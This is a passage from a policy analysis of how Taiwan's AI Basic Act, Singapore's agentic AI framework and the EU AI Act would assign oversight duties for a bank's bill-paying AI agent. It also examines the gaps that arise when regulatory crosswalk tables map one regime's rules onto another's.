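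The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying bills. An agent built only for that purpose is probably not high-risk, however much money it could lose, so the Act's rules on human oversight (Article 14) wouldn't apply. Its provider would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. A customer who wanted lost money back would turn to payment and contract law.

This would change if the bank also used the agent to decide who gets a loan. From 2 December 2027, the software company would have to meet the design duty in Article 14, and the bank would have to assign suitable people to oversee the agent.

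| | Taiwan | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, for an agent that only pays bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The FSC, then the bank once the FSC has set requirements | The bank, as deployer | The agent's provider |
| What they do | The FSC requires warnings, settles liability and helps set up remedies | Limits the agent and has people approve payments | Makes sure customers know they are dealing with AI |
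| Who can question them | A cabinet committee can question the FSC, and the FSC can question the bank | Customers, using information from the bank | The national market surveillance authority |
| Consequences | The Act sets no penalties | None in the framework | Fines |

A crosswalk might reasonably link B6 to Article 14, because both concern people keeping control of AI. In this case, though, the link would wrongly suggest that the software company has an EU oversight duty, and it wouldn't show that in Taiwan the regulator has to act first.

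### If the regulator misses the risk

The Taiwanese process can fail before anyone assesses the agent. The FSC might leave the agent out of the inventory, or include it but mark B6 "no", so that risk doesn't go on to assessment. Unless the FSC finds a possible serious harm under another type, such as A3 (behaviour that departs from human intent), it won't classify the agent as high-risk. The duties to warn customers and settle liability then don't arise, even though the agent is just as likely to misdirect a payment.

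The checklist makes such a mistake hard to trace. An official should mark "no" if a risk could be relevant but falls below the threshold for identifying it, and MODA doesn't define that threshold. Officials don't have to fill in the space for explaining how they reached their answer. *Accountability Capture* (2025) explains that records support accountability by helping an actor explain its conduct to the body that holds it to account. If the FSC left the explanation blank, a legislator investigating the lost NT$600,000 would find a ticked box without a reason.

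MODA's instruction to watch for risks outside the list limits the damage from gaps in it. For example, the March list lacked B6, so a regulator using that list could have caught the payment agent's problem only by looking beyond it.

The instruction helps less when an official wrongly marks a listed risk "no", because that risk is neither new nor unlisted. Authorities must regularly reassess the AI applications in their field, which could correct the mistake, but MODA sets no interval. The checklist has no row for unlisted risks, only a general space for notes at the end. Whatever the official ticked, Article 5 still requires the government to prevent AI from unlawfully harming people's property. That gives critics of the FSC a legal basis for their complaint, but it doesn't specify what the bank should do.

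### Criticism of Taiwan's law

Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission (2025), in *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書*, found no mechanism in the Act for checking that the government carries out its rules on accountability, remedy and compensation. In Bovens's terms, the FSC has duties but answers only to a weak forum. Under Article 6, a cabinet committee supervises AI policy, but its members include ministers and agency heads, and it has to meet only once a year except in emergencies.

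The commission, whose advice isn't binding, asked for clear routes for complaints and compensation, both in and out of court, and for regular publication of cases in which AI has violated people's rights. Publishing the cases would also help with unidentified risks, because the FSC could see from a run of misdirected payments that its "no" was wrong.

Taiwan's audit office could be another forum if it adopted the Dutch practice that 邱 studied, in which agencies must satisfy auditors that their algorithms are sound. But that practice covers AI that the government uses. Auditors could apply it to the payment agent only by examining how well the FSC did its assessment, rather than the bank's software.

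The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* criticised an earlier draft of the law for gaps in accountability and relief, and for principles without guidance on how to carry them out. Article 17 of the enacted law addresses part of this criticism by requiring rules on liability and remedy, but it leaves those rules for later. The association also feared that a clause favouring new technology could override data protection and financial supervision. Article 11 still gives priority to new technology and services when other rules conflict, but only if the result fits the law's basic principles, which include accountability.

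Mok and Chu are more favourable. They argue that a law without specific penalties keeps compliance costs down and leaves room for stricter rules later. But they find it unclear what role civil society will have in shaping policy and monitoring how the government carries it out. Their case for flexibility is reasonable for a new technology, but it depends on the stricter rules being adopted, and until then the customer bears much of the uncertainty.

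### In defence of crosswalks

Defenders of crosswalks can point out that these tables don't change the law. A provider that must manage risks under Article 9 of the AI Act can't avoid that duty by showing a court that a crosswalk matched Article 9 to a less demanding requirement.

Shared lists also help regulators with little expertise. A two-person office assessing AI in fisheries, for example, would at least have to consider privacy, overreliance and runaway agents if it used MODA's list. A crosswalk to the AI RMF or AI Verify would then lead it to measures it could recommend to firms. Without the list and crosswalk, the office might identify nothing, which would be a far greater loss than any caused by merging two categories.

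Both points are sound, but they cover different cases. The first applies where a binding duty and a regulator already protect people, as in the EU. It is little help to a fisheries office in Taiwan that is using the table to write a new duty. If the crosswalk drops the party or the condition, the office may leave it out of the rule, and there will be no older text to correct the mistake from.

### Remedies

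Relationship types such as "intersects with" would show readers that B6 and Article 14 only partly overlap, but the usual labels describe only how the coverage of two entries compares, not who must act. Crosswalk makers could also name the responsible party for each entry, with "sectoral authority" beside B6 and "provider of a high-risk system" beside Article 14. In the payment case, this would prevent more mistakes than a precise set theory label.

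Inside a firm, each duty also needs a named owner. IMDA's framework describes how PwC Singapore assigns duties for a system that drafts reports. The owner of the use case remains accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve the drafts. In the bank, the owner of the payment agent would need the power to switch it off. Otherwise, the owner could become another crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't stop. An internal owner answers only to managers unless a regulator or customer can question the firm.

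Version dates are easy to add and clearly useful. IMDA published its framework in January 2026, and by May a new version had separated platform providers from system providers. A crosswalk from February that used the earlier roles could now point to the wrong company. With a date, readers could see that the crosswalk was older than the new version, but someone would still have to redo the mapping. Dhiman keeps a machine-readable crosswalk under version control, which makes such updates easier to track.

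The most direct way to address duties lost in mapping is to list the unmapped entries, including roles as well as risks. A bank could use the list to see which controls it can't find through the table. A foreign supplier would learn from an entry such as "sectoral authority: no equivalent" that some of Taiwan's rules may not exist yet. The firm or regulator using the list would still have to assign the missing work to someone.

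Dhiman recommends separate verdicts. For the payment agent, these would be probably high-risk in Taiwan, probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and the deployer's responsibility in Singapore. The bank's register should record the reason and the responsible party beside each result. Otherwise a manager could read "not high-risk" in the EU column and drop the approval step for large payments, even though the agent could still send a customer's savings to a stranger.
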